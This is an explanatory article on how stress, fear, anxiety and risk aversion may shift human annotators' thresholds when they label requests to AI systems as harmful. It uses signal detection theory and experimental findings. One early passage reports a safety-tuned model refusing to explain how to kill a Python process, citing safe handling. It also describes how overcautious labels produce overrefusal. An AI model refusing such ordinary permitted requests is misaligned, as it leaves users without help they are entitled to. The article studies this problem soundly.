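# Stress, threat perception and risk aversion in judgments about harmful requests

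## Harmlessness labels and the two ways they go wrong

A harmlessness label is a judgment about whether a request to an AI system, or the system's answer, is harmful, or about which of two answers is safer. Developers use these labels to train assistants to refuse some requests and help with others, to train the classifiers that filter requests and answers, and to score finished models. An evaluator is the person or language model that makes the judgment. Human evaluators are called annotators, and are often contractors or members of a research team.

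Evaluators can mislabel requests in two ways. They can label a harmless request harmful, and a model trained on many such labels may refuse requests it should have answered, which is called overrefusal. They can also label a request harmless when the policy in force counts it as harmful, which is called permissiveness. Some disagreement among evaluators is lasting because they differ in values and training. But they also work while tired, hurried, anxious or upset, and these temporary conditions are called evaluator states. Much of the evidence on whether these states shift harmlessness labels, and in which direction, comes from people doing quite different tasks. It therefore matters whether a claim rests on measurements of annotators, on an inference from another task, or on conjecture.

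The request "How can I kill a Python process?" is harmless. Python is a programming language, and "kill" is the ordinary technical word for stopping a process, which is a running program. But harmful requests use the same verb, so *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a set of test questions for overrefusal, pairs "kill a Python process" with "kill a person". *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) includes an answer in which a safety-tuned model declined the request on the ground that processes and their termination call for safe and responsible handling. An annotator who has never programmed could make the same mistake.

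### How evaluators produce the labels

The simplest format is a single verdict. For *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), three experts read each prompt beside a definition of the relevant risk and called it harmful, potentially harmful or benign. They also judged models' answers, and the researchers used the majority label as the standard for measuring other judges. All three experts agreed on 97.88% of cases before any discussion. Annotators for *Paved with True Intents* (2026), a study of safety classifiers, had less guidance. They saw only the raw prompt and had two intermediate categories between clearly safe and clearly harmful. The guidelines did not specify how certain an annotator had to be to choose one category over the next, so each had to draw the line herself and could draw it differently from one hour to the next.

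Ratings measure the degree of danger. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026), four annotators scored answers for safety from 0 to 5, where 2 meant moderate safety issues and 3 meant minor concerns or generally acceptable content. A six-point scale has five thresholds that could drift, whereas a yes-or-no verdict has only one.

Much of preference training uses comparisons. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking four answers yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then used its scores to train the assistant. The contractors also rated overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer contained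 violent content or gave harmful advice. Any two contractors agreed about 73% of the time.

The team on that project at first asked labelers whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. The team also prioritized helpfulness during training, even when a user asked for something potentially harmful, but told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same labeler could therefore correctly prefer one answer during training and a different one in the final evaluation.

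Labels also depend on whether the evaluator judges the request or the whole exchange. If a model refuses to answer "How do I kill a person?", the request is harmful but the exchange is harmless. In an audit of 1,050 pairs of prompt and answer, *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compared existing labels on the prompts with two annotators' labels on the exchanges. The existing labels agreed with one annotator's only 61% of the time and with the other's only 57%. Most of the disagreements involved malicious prompts that had received safe answers.

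The two annotators in that audit agreed on 92.6% of the pairs, but one marked 161 pairs harmful and the other 103. These figures imply that the first annotator alone marked about 68 pairs and the second alone about 10. This lopsided disagreement suggests that they saw much the same danger but had different thresholds for calling it harmful. It does not show which of them was right, or whether either would have applied the same threshold a week later.

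### Threshold and sensitivity

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1940s and 1950s for problems such as reading radar screens, distinguishes the two things that the audit does not separate. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) applies the theory to people who decide whether a social media post breaks a policy against bullying, and the same approach applies to harmful requests with little change. The evaluator gathers evidence for and against harm and combines it into a single quantity x, the item's apparent danger. She labels the item harmful if x exceeds her threshold t, also called the criterion. A false alarm is a harmless item labeled harmful, and a miss is a harmful item labeled harmless.

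Apparent danger varies from item to item within each class. In the standard model the harmless items follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and the harmful items follow N(d′,1). The distance d′ between the two means is the evaluator's sensitivity: the larger it is, the less the two classes overlap and the better she tells them apart, wherever she puts the threshold. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, then

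false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t)

miss rate = Φ(t − d′)

An annotator with d′ = 2 and a threshold of 1.0, halfway between the means, has a false alarm rate and a miss rate of 15.9% each. If the Python question, because of its verb, has an apparent danger of 0.8 for her, which is high for a harmless request, she labels it harmless. If her threshold then falls to 0.7 and nothing else changes, she labels the same question harmful, although it looks no more dangerous to her than before. Her false alarm rate rises to 24.2% and her miss rate falls to 9.7%. A threshold of 1.3 would instead give her a false alarm rate of 9.7% and a miss rate of 24.2%.

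When most requests are harmless, the tradeoff between false alarms and misses looks more even from the rates alone than it is. If 100 of 1,000 requests are harmful, moving from 1.0 to 0.7 adds about 75 false alarms and removes about 6 misses.

| Sensitivity d′ | Threshold | False alarm rate | Miss rate | False alarms among 900 harmless | Misses among 100 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 143 | 16 |
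| 2 | 0.7 | 24.2% | 9.7% | 218 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 9.7% | 24.2% | 87 | 24 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 22.7% | 22.7% | 204 | 23 |

In the last row, the annotator's sensitivity has dropped from 2 to 1.5, perhaps because she is skimming, while her threshold is still unbiased, halfway between the means. Both error rates rise to 22.7%. A shifted threshold reduces one error but increases the other. As Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) point out in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, an evaluator of given sensitivity cannot reduce misses without adding false alarms. A loss of sensitivity brings no such reduction in either error. A manager who tracked only false alarms would see 24.2% for the shifted threshold and 22.7% for the loss of sensitivity, and might well take them for the same problem. To tell them apart she needs both error rates, which requires items whose correct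 labels she already knows.

Given the two rates, the calculation runs backwards. Let H be the hit rate, the share of harmful items labeled harmful, let F be the false alarm rate, and let z be the inverse of Φ. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where c is the threshold measured from the midpoint between the two means. A negative c means a readiness to say "harmful". The annotator at 0.7 has H = 0.903 and F = 0.242, which gives d′ = 2 and c = −0.3. *Challenging the fixed-criterion model of perceptual decision-making* gives the conversion between the two scales, which for these distributions is t = c + d′/2.

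A reported change in c is hard to interpret unless sensitivity (d′) held steady, because c depends on d′ as well as on the annotator's threshold. Suppose d′ falls to 1.5 and the annotator leaves her threshold at 1.0. Her false alarms stay at 15.9%, her misses rise to 30.9%, and c goes from 0 to 0.25. By this measure she has become more permissive, though she still requires as much apparent danger as before to label a request harmful.

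Researchers have begun to apply the same two measures to language models, counting a refusal as a verdict of "harmful". In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The average c was 0.302 with prompts that stressed refusal and 0.553 with prompts that stressed direct answers, and every model shifted in the same direction. Sensitivity changed less, and without a consistent pattern across models. So changing the instructions can shift a threshold while leaving discrimination largely unchanged, at least in language models. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same formulas but adds 0.5 to each count of refusals and 1 to each number of requests, because z is infinite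 for an evaluator who makes no errors of one kind. Any audit of annotators would need this correction too.

The model assumes two overlapping humps, and *Fairness On The Ground* notes that it gives wrong estimates if items really fall into three groups: obviously harmful, obviously harmless and truly ambiguous. Harmfulness labels could easily follow that pattern. A low d′ may reflect either hard items or an annotator who rushes and doesn't care about errors. The theory also needs a correct answer for every item. In the bullying example, that answer is the judgment of an expert in applying the written policy, so what counts as a false alarm depends on the policy as well as on the annotator.

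Comparisons fit the scheme less well. An evaluator who only has to say which of two answers is safer needs no threshold, because anything that makes both look more dangerous by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. But if she has to say which answer is better overall, she must weigh safety against usefulness, and the weight she gives safety could shift just as a threshold can.

### Where the threshold should be

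The best threshold depends on how common harmful items are and how serious each type of error is. A threshold of 1.0 equalizes the two error rates, which is not necessarily desirable.

Let p be the share of harmful items, and suppose that correct labels cost nothing. For an item of apparent danger x, the evaluator should say "harmful" whenever the expected cost of passing it exceeds the expected cost of flagging it:

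P(harmful | x) × cost of a miss > P(harmless | x) × cost of a false alarm

By Bayes' rule the ratio of the two probabilities is the prior odds, p/(1−p), times the likelihood ratio, which for two normal distributions of equal spread is exp(d′x − d′²/2). The condition becomes

exp(d′x − d′²/2) > B, where B = [(1−p)/p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

Taking logarithms and solving for x gives the best threshold:

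x* = d′/2 + ln(B)/d′

*Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* (Maniscalco, Charles and Peters, 2024) gives an equivalent formula with x measured from the midpoint, so the term d′/2 drops out. This version also allows for rewards for correct answers.

With p = 0.1 and misses 20 times as bad as false alarms, B is 9/20 = 0.45 and x* is about 0.6. An annotator with a threshold of 1.0 would then be too lenient, and the slip to 0.7 would be an improvement. If the two errors are equally bad, B is 9 and x* is about 2.1. She would then miss 54 of the 100 harmful requests and flag only 16 harmless ones, and no other threshold would give fewer errors in total. Few developers would accept that result, which suggests they do not consider the two errors equally bad.

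Moving from 1.0 to 0.7 adds 75 false alarms and prevents 6.2 misses, so it helps if a miss is more than about 12 times as bad as a false alarm and does harm if the ratio is lower. Caution is therefore an error only relative to a stated policy and a stated weighting of misses against false alarms. Maniscalco and colleagues make the general point that optimality always means optimality for some definite goal.

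One can also start from the behavior and ask what costs would justify it. *Fairness On The Ground* derives the implied ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm:

implied ratio = [(1−p)/p] × exp(d′²/2 − t·d′)

For the annotator in the example, a threshold of 1.0 implies a ratio of 9, a threshold of 0.7 a ratio of about 16, and a threshold of 1.3 a ratio of about 5. The theory describes her behavior, so she need not have any such number in mind, and she could hardly report her threshold. But the ratio shows what is at stake if an evaluator's state moves the threshold by 0.3, because the labels then express a different policy from the one the developer chose, even though no one decided to change it.

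The best threshold also depends on sensitivity. If misses are still treated as 20 times as bad as false alarms but d′ falls from 2 to 1.5, the best threshold drops from 0.6 to about 0.2. At that threshold, the annotator would flag 41% of harmless requests and still miss 10% of harmful ones. An annotator who knows she is tired and cannot trust her reading therefore has good reason to flag more, and a rise in false alarms late in a shift could in principle be a sensible adjustment to worse evidence.

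People probably do not adjust this well. Koß, de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law*, summarize experiments in which people classified hard-to-distinguish stimuli. When the rewards for the two responses became unequal, people moved their thresholds too little. When one kind of stimulus became more common, they came closer to the best threshold but often still fell short. If the same holds for labeling, telling annotators that misses are 20 times as bad will not by itself bring them to 0.6. This is an inference, since the experiments used perceptual tasks and did not involve harmful requests.

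### Stress, fear, anxiety and risk aversion

Ordinary speech uses the names of several conditions that might move a threshold interchangeably. *Neurobiological links between stress and anxiety* (Daviu, Bruchas and colleagues, 2019) defines a stress response as the emergency state an organism enters when a real or perceived threat challenges its internal balance. Acute stress is the short-lived form, a physical and mental response that includes a rise in the hormone cortisol. Fear is the emotional response to a threat that seems imminent, and anxiety is the anticipation of one that may come later. In the paper's example, a person feels fear on meeting an aggressive dog and anxiety on the way to visit a friend who owns one. The paper also separates state anxiety, which a situation provokes, from trait anxiety, a lasting disposition to be anxious. Only state anxiety is an evaluator state, though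 trait anxiety makes it more likely.

These boundaries are less firm than the definitions suggest. *The impact of anxiety upon cognition*, a review of experiments in which volunteers wait for rare and unpredictable electric shocks, treats fear and anxiety as separable in behavior, in the brain and in their response to drugs. *Understanding the heterogeneity of anxiety using a translational neuroscience approach* calls the evidence for that separation unclear and adds that patients, clinicians and scientists use the words inconsistently. For labeling, the source of the emotion may matter as much as its name. An annotator may well feel both integral emotion, such as distress at the graphic request being judged, and incidental emotion, which has a source unrelated to the task, as the volunteers' anxiety about shocks does.

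Perceived threat is an assessment that something is dangerous, and an annotator can make that assessment about a request for bomb-making instructions while staying calm. In signal detection theory, it corresponds to x. If anxiety made every request look more dangerous by 0.3, both distributions would move right by 0.3, and a threshold left at 1.0 would produce the same error rates as a threshold lowered to 0.7 with no such shift. It is therefore impossible to tell from labels alone whether an annotator sees more danger in every request or has become stricter about the danger she sees.

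Risk aversion is a preference for less variable outcomes. In an example from Lynn and colleagues, a risk-averse person takes a certain $50 over an even chance of $25 or $75, although the average is the same. The only uncertainty in that choice is how the gamble will turn out. The annotator with the Python question may also be unsure what kind of request she is reading. Economists have mostly studied uncertainty about outcomes, and signal detection theorists have mostly studied uncertainty about what a signal is, but Lynn and colleagues argue that everyday decisions commonly involve both. They predict that risk-averse people will set their thresholds to reduce their exposure to variable outcomes.

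Two conjectural cases illustrate how risk aversion could bias labels in either direction. In the first, most misses pass unnoticed but a few lead to serious harm or a reprimand, while false alarms have small, predictable consequences. A risk-averse annotator would then flag more requests than the average consequences justify. In the second, her employer punishes false alarms rarely but severely, and the same aversion would push her toward permissiveness.

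A threatening situation can also leave the threshold unchanged. In *Acute threat enhances perceptual sensitivity without affecting the decision criterion*, participants looked for a faint striped pattern, on some trials under threat of a shock. Threat improved their sensitivity but did not change their threshold for reporting the pattern, contrary to one hypothesis, which was that threat would make them readier to report it to be safe.

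## Acute stress and willingness to take risks

Most experiments on stress and choice use gambles. A participant gives a speech to expressionless judges or holds an arm in ice water, then chooses repeatedly between a sure sum of money and a chance of a larger one. The average effect of stress on these choices is small, and its direction varies between experiments. Even if stress did make people more willing to gamble, stressed annotators would not necessarily label more doubtful requests as harmless, because that is not always the riskier choice.

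### The stress response and how laboratories produce it

The body reacts to a stressor at two speeds. The sympathetic nervous system releases adrenaline and noradrenaline at once, and the heart beats faster. Hormonal signals from the brain also cause the adrenal glands to release cortisol more slowly, with a peak about 20 to 40 minutes after the stressor begins, according to Pabst, Brand and Wolf (2013). In *Prolonged Effects of Acute Stress on Decision-Making under Risk* (Yamakawa, Ohira and colleagues, 2016), stressed men had more adrenaline in their blood than unstressed men just after the stressor, but the groups no longer differed half an hour later. Cortisol also has delayed effects through changes in gene activity, and *Acute stress alters individual risk taking in a time-dependent manner* (Bendahan, Goette and colleagues, 2016) places these effects roughly one to four hours after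 the stressor. An annotator who has just quarreled with a supervisor is therefore in a different bodily state than she will be 40 minutes later, even if she would call herself stressed both times.

The usual laboratory stressor is the Trier Social Stress Test, a mock job interview followed by mental arithmetic. *Acute stress affects risk taking but not ambiguity aversion* (Buckert, Schwieren and colleagues, 2014) used it with groups of four. Each participant had two minutes to argue that they were the best candidate for a dream job, and two more to count backwards, for example from 2034 in steps of 17. A man and a woman in white coats watched without reacting while two cameras filmed. The control group read silently and did sums that nobody checked.

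Cold water is a quicker way to induce stress. In *Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making* (2016), Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues had people hold one arm in water at 0 to 4 °C for three minutes, while controls used lukewarm water. For *Making decisions immediately post-stress* (2025), Mulay, Doehring and colleagues needed a stressor that works inside a brain scanner. Their participants solved subtraction problems under a time limit that was always shorter than their own average response time, while a bar on the screen showed how they were doing.

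These procedures may not be interchangeable. Dickerson and Kemeny (2004) cite animal research in which physical and psychological stressors act through different neural pathways. The procedures also do not work on everyone. Only 26 of the 55 people whom Buckert and colleagues put through the interview had a robust cortisol response, and Parslow and Rose (2022), in *Stress and risk*, found a response in about 53% of their stressed participants. If cortisol matters, the average for a "stressed" group understates its effect, because cortisol hardly rose in about half the group.

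### What stressed people do with gambles

Starcke and Brand (2016) combined 32 datasets with 1,829 participants in the meta-analysis *Effects of stress on decisions under uncertainty*. Stress made people somewhat more inclined to seek rewards and take risks, with an effect size of d = 0.17. Here d is the difference between the stressed and unstressed averages, divided by the standard deviation among people. If scores follow a normal distribution, a d of 0.17 means that the average stressed person takes more risk than 57% of unstressed people, compared with 50% if stress had no effect. This d is unrelated to the sensitivity d′ of signal detection theory, and it cannot be read as a shift of 0.17 in an annotator's threshold.

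The effect of acute stress on risk taking was 0.26 in tasks where taking risks was disadvantageous and 0.01 in the others. If stress gave people an appetite for risk, they should also take more risks when doing so isn't disadvantageous, so this difference suggests that stress may instead make people choose worse. In the Game of Dice Task, for example, players bet on a single number or a combination of numbers. A single number pays the most but wins only one time in six, and the riskier bets have lower expected value. Good players avoid these bets, so anything that makes people play worse, including carelessness, increases risky betting.

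Individual experiments vary far more than the small average effect might suggest:

| Experiment | People | Stressor | When they gambled | Effect of stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokol-Hessner and colleagues | 120 | Cold water | About 10 minutes after | None found |
| Parslow and Rose | 194 | Interview and arithmetic | 35 minutes after onset | None found |
| Bendahan and colleagues | 352 | Interview and arithmetic | At once, or 20 or 45 minutes after onset | More risk at once, no clear difference later |
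| Buckert and colleagues | 75 | Interview and arithmetic | At once | More risk for gains, only in the 26 with a cortisol response |
| Mulay and colleagues | 40 | Timed arithmetic | At once | Slightly less risk |
| Yamakawa and colleagues | 26 | Interview and arithmetic | 2 hours after | Less risk for gains |

Sokol-Hessner and colleagues objected to the measure that most earlier researchers had used, the share of gambles a person accepts. Someone may accept fewer gambles because she dislikes chance, because she gives losses more weight than gains, or because she chooses more or less consistently than before. To separate these causes, the team tested each person on two days, about five days apart, with ice water or lukewarm water on each day, and fitted a model to 150 choices a day:

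value of gaining x = x^ρ

value of losing x = −λ · x^ρ

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + exp(−μ · [value of gamble − value of sure option]))

Here ρ is the person's attitude to risk, with a value below 1 meaning risk aversion for gains, λ is loss aversion, the extra weight given to losses, and μ is how consistently the person chooses. The group averages were ρ = 0.92, λ = 2.22 and μ = 25.9 without stress, and 0.92, 2.19 and 25.8 after ice water. With the unstressed values, a person facing an even chance of losing $5 would need a possible gain of about $11.90 to accept the gamble, compared with about $11.70 with the stressed values. Coming back for a second day had more effect, raising λ to 2.57 and the required gain to about $14.

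This result makes a large effect of ice water on gambling unlikely, but it does not rule out a small one. The 95% interval for the change in ρ ran from −0.05 to 0.06, and the standard deviation of ρ across people was 0.24. The interval therefore extends about a quarter of a standard deviation toward risk taking. By this rough comparison, an effect as small as Starcke and Brand's average would fit inside the interval.

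Parslow and Rose registered their hypotheses in advance and expected stress to increase risk taking. Participants made 20 choices between a safer and a riskier coin toss. A risk-neutral person would have picked the safer one seven times. Unstressed participants picked it 12.67 times on average and stressed participants 13.16 times, a difference that was not significant. In a Bayesian comparison, the data were 12 times more likely if stress had no effect than if it increased risk taking. But the comparison assumed that any increase was as likely as not to have an effect size above 0.7, so the result is much stronger evidence against a large increase than against one of 0.17.

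### Why the experiments disagree

Timing is the most popular explanation. Bendahan and colleagues asked each participant for the lowest chance of winning 20 Swiss francs that he or she would accept over a sure 10. A risk-neutral person would answer 50%, and the unstressed participants averaged about 65%. People tested right after the stressor accepted lower chances than the unstressed participants did, and the difference faded in the groups tested later. The researchers describe a gradual shift from boldness to caution, although the later difference from the control group was not significant. They also acknowledge that the design was flawed because people tested late had just been through a second round of stress.

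Pabst and colleagues found the opposite sequence in the dice game, with safer bets 5 and 18 minutes after the stressor began and riskier ones at 28 minutes. Bendahan and colleagues suggest the results differ because the dice game involves losses as well as gains, while their own game involved only gains. But Mulay and colleagues also offered only gains, and they found less risk taking right after stress. Their participants chose the risky option 37.1% of the time after stress and 40.9% after the easier arithmetic. They finished in about 20 minutes, before cortisol would normally peak. But every participant did both conditions in that time, so half made their "unstressed" choices after the stressful task.

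People with more cortisol do not generally take more or less risk, as they should if the cortisol peak drove risk taking. In *Unpacking the link between hormonal fluctuations and risk-taking*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2025) combined 66 estimates from 3,933 people and found that cortisol had an effect of −0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.09. Testosterone and estradiol had small positive effects of 0.22 and 0.20. In *Risky decision-making in the balloon analogue risk task*, Fricke, Alexander and colleagues (2025) gave 96 adults cortisol tablets, a drug that raises noradrenaline, both or neither. The participants then inflated virtual balloons that earned more with each click but could burst. Neither drug had a substantial effect on how far they inflated the balloons.

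The drugs also left the participants' mood unchanged, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of *feeling* stressed. But together with the meta-analysis, it casts doubt on Buckert and colleagues' finding that stress increased risk taking only in people with a cortisol response. The 26 people who had that response were not assigned to have it, and they may have differed from the other participants from the start.

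The distinction between gains and losses does not explain the differing results either. According to Buckert and colleagues, an earlier experiment by Porcelli and Delgado found less risk taking for gains and more for losses, while another group found less risk taking for losses and no change for gains. Sex does not reliably explain the differences either. Pighin, Fornasiero and colleagues (2025) write in *Stress awareness and decision-making under uncertainty* that stress typically makes men take more risks and women fewer. Parslow and Rose saw a hint of greater caution among their 85 women, but their Bayesian analysis found nearly equal support for an effect and for no effect. Bendahan and colleagues found no difference between the sexes.

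Gray, Malone and Shields (2025), in *Acute stress differentially influences risky decision-making processes by sex*, reported yet another pattern. They fitted a model of the same general kind as Sokol-Hessner's to the choices of 147 people and found that stress increased risky choices overall. Stressed women sought risk when gains were at stake and chose less consistently, while stressed men showed very little loss aversion and judged probabilities less well. The money was hypothetical, according to the University of Arkansas's Fulbright Review, whereas Sokol-Hessner and colleagues' participants played for real money. This difference may not explain the conflicting results. In related research on choices between money now and more money later, *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* pooled 14 effects and found that it made no difference whether the money was real.

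Small samples could produce much of this disagreement by themselves. Sokol-Hessner and colleagues found that studies in this field average about 60 participants. With 30 people in each of two groups, an experiment has a 90% chance of detecting an effect only if d is about 0.85 or larger. Parslow and Rose, with 194 people, could reliably detect a d of 0.47. Detecting 0.17 with the same reliability would take about 1,450 people. When a true effect is this small, most small experiments will miss it, and those that do report a significant result will exaggerate the effect or sometimes get its direction wrong. Splitting the sample by sex, by cortisol response or by gains and losses adds comparisons that can be significant by chance. Of the 16 earlier studies Parslow and Rose listed, eight found more risk taking in at least one subgroup or condition, six found less, and 15 found no significant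 effect in at least one.

Random errors can also look like a change in preference. Suppose a person faces ten choices and prefers the safe option in eight of them, but clicks the wrong button 10% of the time. She will choose the safe option 7.4 times on average and look bolder than she is. If she prefers the safe option in only two of the ten, she will choose it 2.6 times on average and look more cautious than she is. Participants in most of these experiments are risk averse, so extra errors would usually make them look bolder.

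Parslow and Rose checked for such errors by counting how often people went back to the safer lottery after the riskier one had become more attractive. Stressed participants did this 1.63 times on average and unstressed participants 1.99 times, but this difference was again not significant. So errors do not explain their result, though they could explain some earlier findings, since hardly anyone had measured them.

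### Working memory and cognitive control

Stress has a clearer effect on the mental work that labeling requires. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, a 2016 meta-analysis, found that acute stress impairs working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, and cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between rules or tasks. Brain scans by Mulay and colleagues may reflect this impairment. Participants had less activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in cognitive control, when they gambled after stress. The researchers suggest that people took fewer risks because the sure option never varied and so required less thought.

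An annotator relies on both abilities. She may have to remember that the policy forbids instructions for making a weapon but allows fiction about one, then read a long request to find out which it is. If she loses track of the rule or of an earlier paragraph, her impression of the danger becomes less accurate, so her sensitivity falls and she makes more errors of both kinds. This is an inference from memory and switching tasks, since the meta-analysis did not cover labeling.

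Memory lapses can, however, cause more of one kind of error than the other. An annotator who forgets the exception for fiction will produce false alarms, while one who forgets a whole category of prohibited advice will produce misses. An auditor could mistake either pattern for a shifted threshold. The direction would depend on which parts of the policy are hardest to remember. If the policy is a simple prohibition with a long list of exceptions, annotators would tend to forget the exceptions and overrefuse.

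Gambling experiments offer only limited support for the idea that stress makes choices erratic. Gray and colleagues found that stressed women chose less consistently, but Sokol-Hessner and colleagues found no change in consistency, and Lüpken, Schnitzler and Kalenscher (2025) found that changes in stress hormones did not reduce it. These tasks may have been too easy to reveal an effect, since comparing two coin tosses strains working memory much less than applying several pages of policy does.

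### From gambles to labels

If stress does increase risk taking a little, it would make an annotator more permissive only where passing a request feels riskier than flagging it, which, as with risk aversion, depends on how her employer treats each error. Suppose she thinks a request has a 10% chance of being harmful, and her employer finds every error and deducts $9 for a miss and $1 for a false alarm. Passing the request gives her a 10% chance of losing $9, while flagging it gives her a 90% chance of losing $1. Each choice costs her 90 cents on average, but the outcome of passing varies much more, with a standard deviation of $2.70 against $0.30. Greater willingness to take risks would therefore lead her to pass more requests.

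Rare but heavy fines for false alarms reverse this. Suppose a miss costs her $1, and the employer fines her $10 for a false alarm but catches her on only 1% of requests like this one. Both choices then cost 10 cents on average, but the standard deviation is about $1 for flagging and $0.30 for not flagging. The same change in her attitude to risk would now produce more false alarms. An experiment on gambles cannot show which of these cases is closer to a given workplace.

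A middle category such as "potentially harmful" complicates the prediction further. It may feel like the safest answer to annotators because it is never completely wrong. A bolder annotator would then use it less and give more firm verdicts, both harmful and harmless. The share of requests she labels harmful might hardly change.

Gambles also come with stated odds, whereas an annotator has to judge how likely a request is to be harmful. Buckert and colleagues tested a situation closer to the annotator's by hiding some or all of the information about the odds. People with a strong cortisol response took more risks when the odds were visible, but even their choices did not change under stress when the odds were hidden. If that result holds up, it weakens the case for applying findings on gambles to labels, because annotators rarely know the odds.

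Labeling projects can last for weeks, and prolonged stress may have different effects from brief stress. *Willingness to wait covaries with endogenous variation in cortisol* contrasts the many null results for acute stress with experiments in which researchers induced chronic stress and risk aversion rose. Sokol-Hessner and colleagues describe one in which giving people cortisol for eight days made them gamble less. But they also cite a study that used hair samples to estimate people's cortisol over two months. It found no link between cortisol and attitudes to risk, and people with more cortisol were less loss averse.

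The largest difference is that a label affects other people. If the annotator misses a harmful request, a stranger may be harmed, and if she flags a harmless one, a user goes without help. People treat choices that involve others differently from private gambles. In *The Effects of Social Context and Acute Stress on Decision Making*, unstressed participants staked as much on a partner's trustworthiness as on a matched gamble. Stressed participants put more money into the gamble but were no more willing to trust a partner.

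Bendahan and colleagues also tested a situation closer to the annotator's. In a second version of their game, a stranger received 10 francs if the participant took the sure sum and nothing if the participant gambled. Stressed participants gambled at lower odds than unstressed ones, and so gave less weight to the stranger's loss. The difference was not significant in a regression that also included cortisol responses. If the difference is real, it seems to predict that stressed annotators would be more permissive, but participants had a personal reason to gamble, whereas an annotator gains nothing by passing a dangerous request. A stressed annotator might also care less about the users she turns away. If her concern for victims and users shrank by the same proportion, their relative weight would not change, and neither would the best threshold. Her own interests would count for relatively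 more, so whether she became more permissive or more cautious would depend on which errors her employer penalizes.

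## Fear, anxiety and the detection of threat

On average, acute stress makes people gamble slightly more, whereas fear and anxiety make them more cautious. Frightened people also expect more bad outcomes, which suggests that an anxious annotator would label more doubtful requests as harmful. But people waiting for an electric shock have mostly kept the same threshold for reporting a threat as when they were safe. The clearest shift in that threshold appeared in police officers who faced return fire, whose situation has little in common with an annotator's.

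### Fear and estimates of risk

*The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) combines 136 effects from 68 independent samples, totalling 9,544 people. In the original studies, some researchers frightened participants, for instance with film clips or by asking them to recall a frightening event. Others used questionnaires to measure how fearful or anxious people generally were. The researchers then measured either risky choices, such as choosing between a sure $10 and an even chance of $20, or estimates of risk, such as the likelihood that someone would break into a car left unlocked overnight.

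More fear was associated with less risk taking or higher estimates of risk. The average correlation was r = 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation between people. For two groups of equal size, this converts to d = 0.45 (using d = 2r/√(1 − r²)), compared with d = 0.17 in the opposite direction for acute stress. However, much of the evidence on fear is correlational. In the experiments that induced fear, the unweighted average correlation was only 0.15, or d = 0.30. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average frightened person in these experiments was more cautious than about 62% of the comparison group.

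Estimating risk is closer to labeling than choosing between gambles is, because an annotator often has to judge how likely a request is to lead to harm. Fear affected risk estimates and choices about equally, with unweighted average effects of 0.17 and 0.19. If fear raises an annotator's estimate of the risk in every request, her labels will change just as they would if she had a lower threshold for calling a request harmful.

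The results varied widely. Individual correlations ranged from −0.52 to 0.84, and nine of the 136 were negative, four of them significantly. Cochran's Q, a measure of how far effects scatter around their average, was 1,211, when sampling error alone would give about 135. Wake and colleagues found two features that explained some of this scatter. In studies that measured fear without inducing it, the average correlation was 0.33 for people with diagnosed anxiety disorders and 0.16 for the rest. For risky choices, the average was 0.31 when the rewards were real and 0.14 when they were not. Yet the lowest and highest correlations both came from studies with real rewards, so most of the variation remains unexplained.

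Stronger fear did not bring more caution either. Across 53 comparisons, the difference in reported fear between the more and less fearful groups was barely related to the difference in their risk taking (r = 0.11, not significant). Knowing that one team is badly frightened and another mildly worried therefore would not help a supervisor predict which team's labels have shifted further. The data also cannot show whether fear and anxiety have different effects, because the usual questionnaires mix the two. One common inventory includes questions about being scared, nervous, anxious and worried.

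Anxiety could make people cautious by increasing their dislike of uncertain outcomes or by making losses weigh more heavily on them. Charpentier, Aylward and colleagues (2017), in *Enhanced Risk Aversion, But Not Loss Aversion, in Unmedicated Pathological Anxiety*, separated these two effects using a gambling task with 25 patients and 23 healthy people. The patients were more averse to risk than the healthy people, but not more averse to loss. If the same holds for annotators, anxiety would push them toward the label with more predictable consequences for them, and that label might not be "harmful".

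### Fear and anger

Annotators may be angry as well as afraid, and one influential theory predicts that the two emotions have opposite effects on how people judge risk. Lerner and Keltner proposed in 2000 that an emotion disposes people to see new events the way they saw the event that caused it. Fear comes with a sense of uncertainty and lack of control, so a frightened person judges the next situation riskier, while anger comes with a sense of certainty and control, so an angry person judges it safer. On this account, an annotator who fears losing her job should flag more requests, and one who is furious with her supervisor should flag fewer.

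In *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), Lerner and Keltner reported this pattern both in people prone to fear or anger and in people they had made afraid or angry. Angry people's estimates of risk were closer to those of happy people than to those of frightened people.

Later tests have supported the theory only in part. Lu, Efendić and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated three of the four original experiments with 780 Americans. They measured lasting dispositions and induced no emotions. As the theory predicts, people prone to fear were more pessimistic about their future overall, and people prone to anger were more optimistic. But fear did not predict how much risk people preferred to take. And for bad events alone, anger and fear both went with pessimism, with regression coefficients of −0.20 and −0.22. Since a harmlessness label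 concerns a possible bad event, this gives little reason to expect angry annotators to be permissive.

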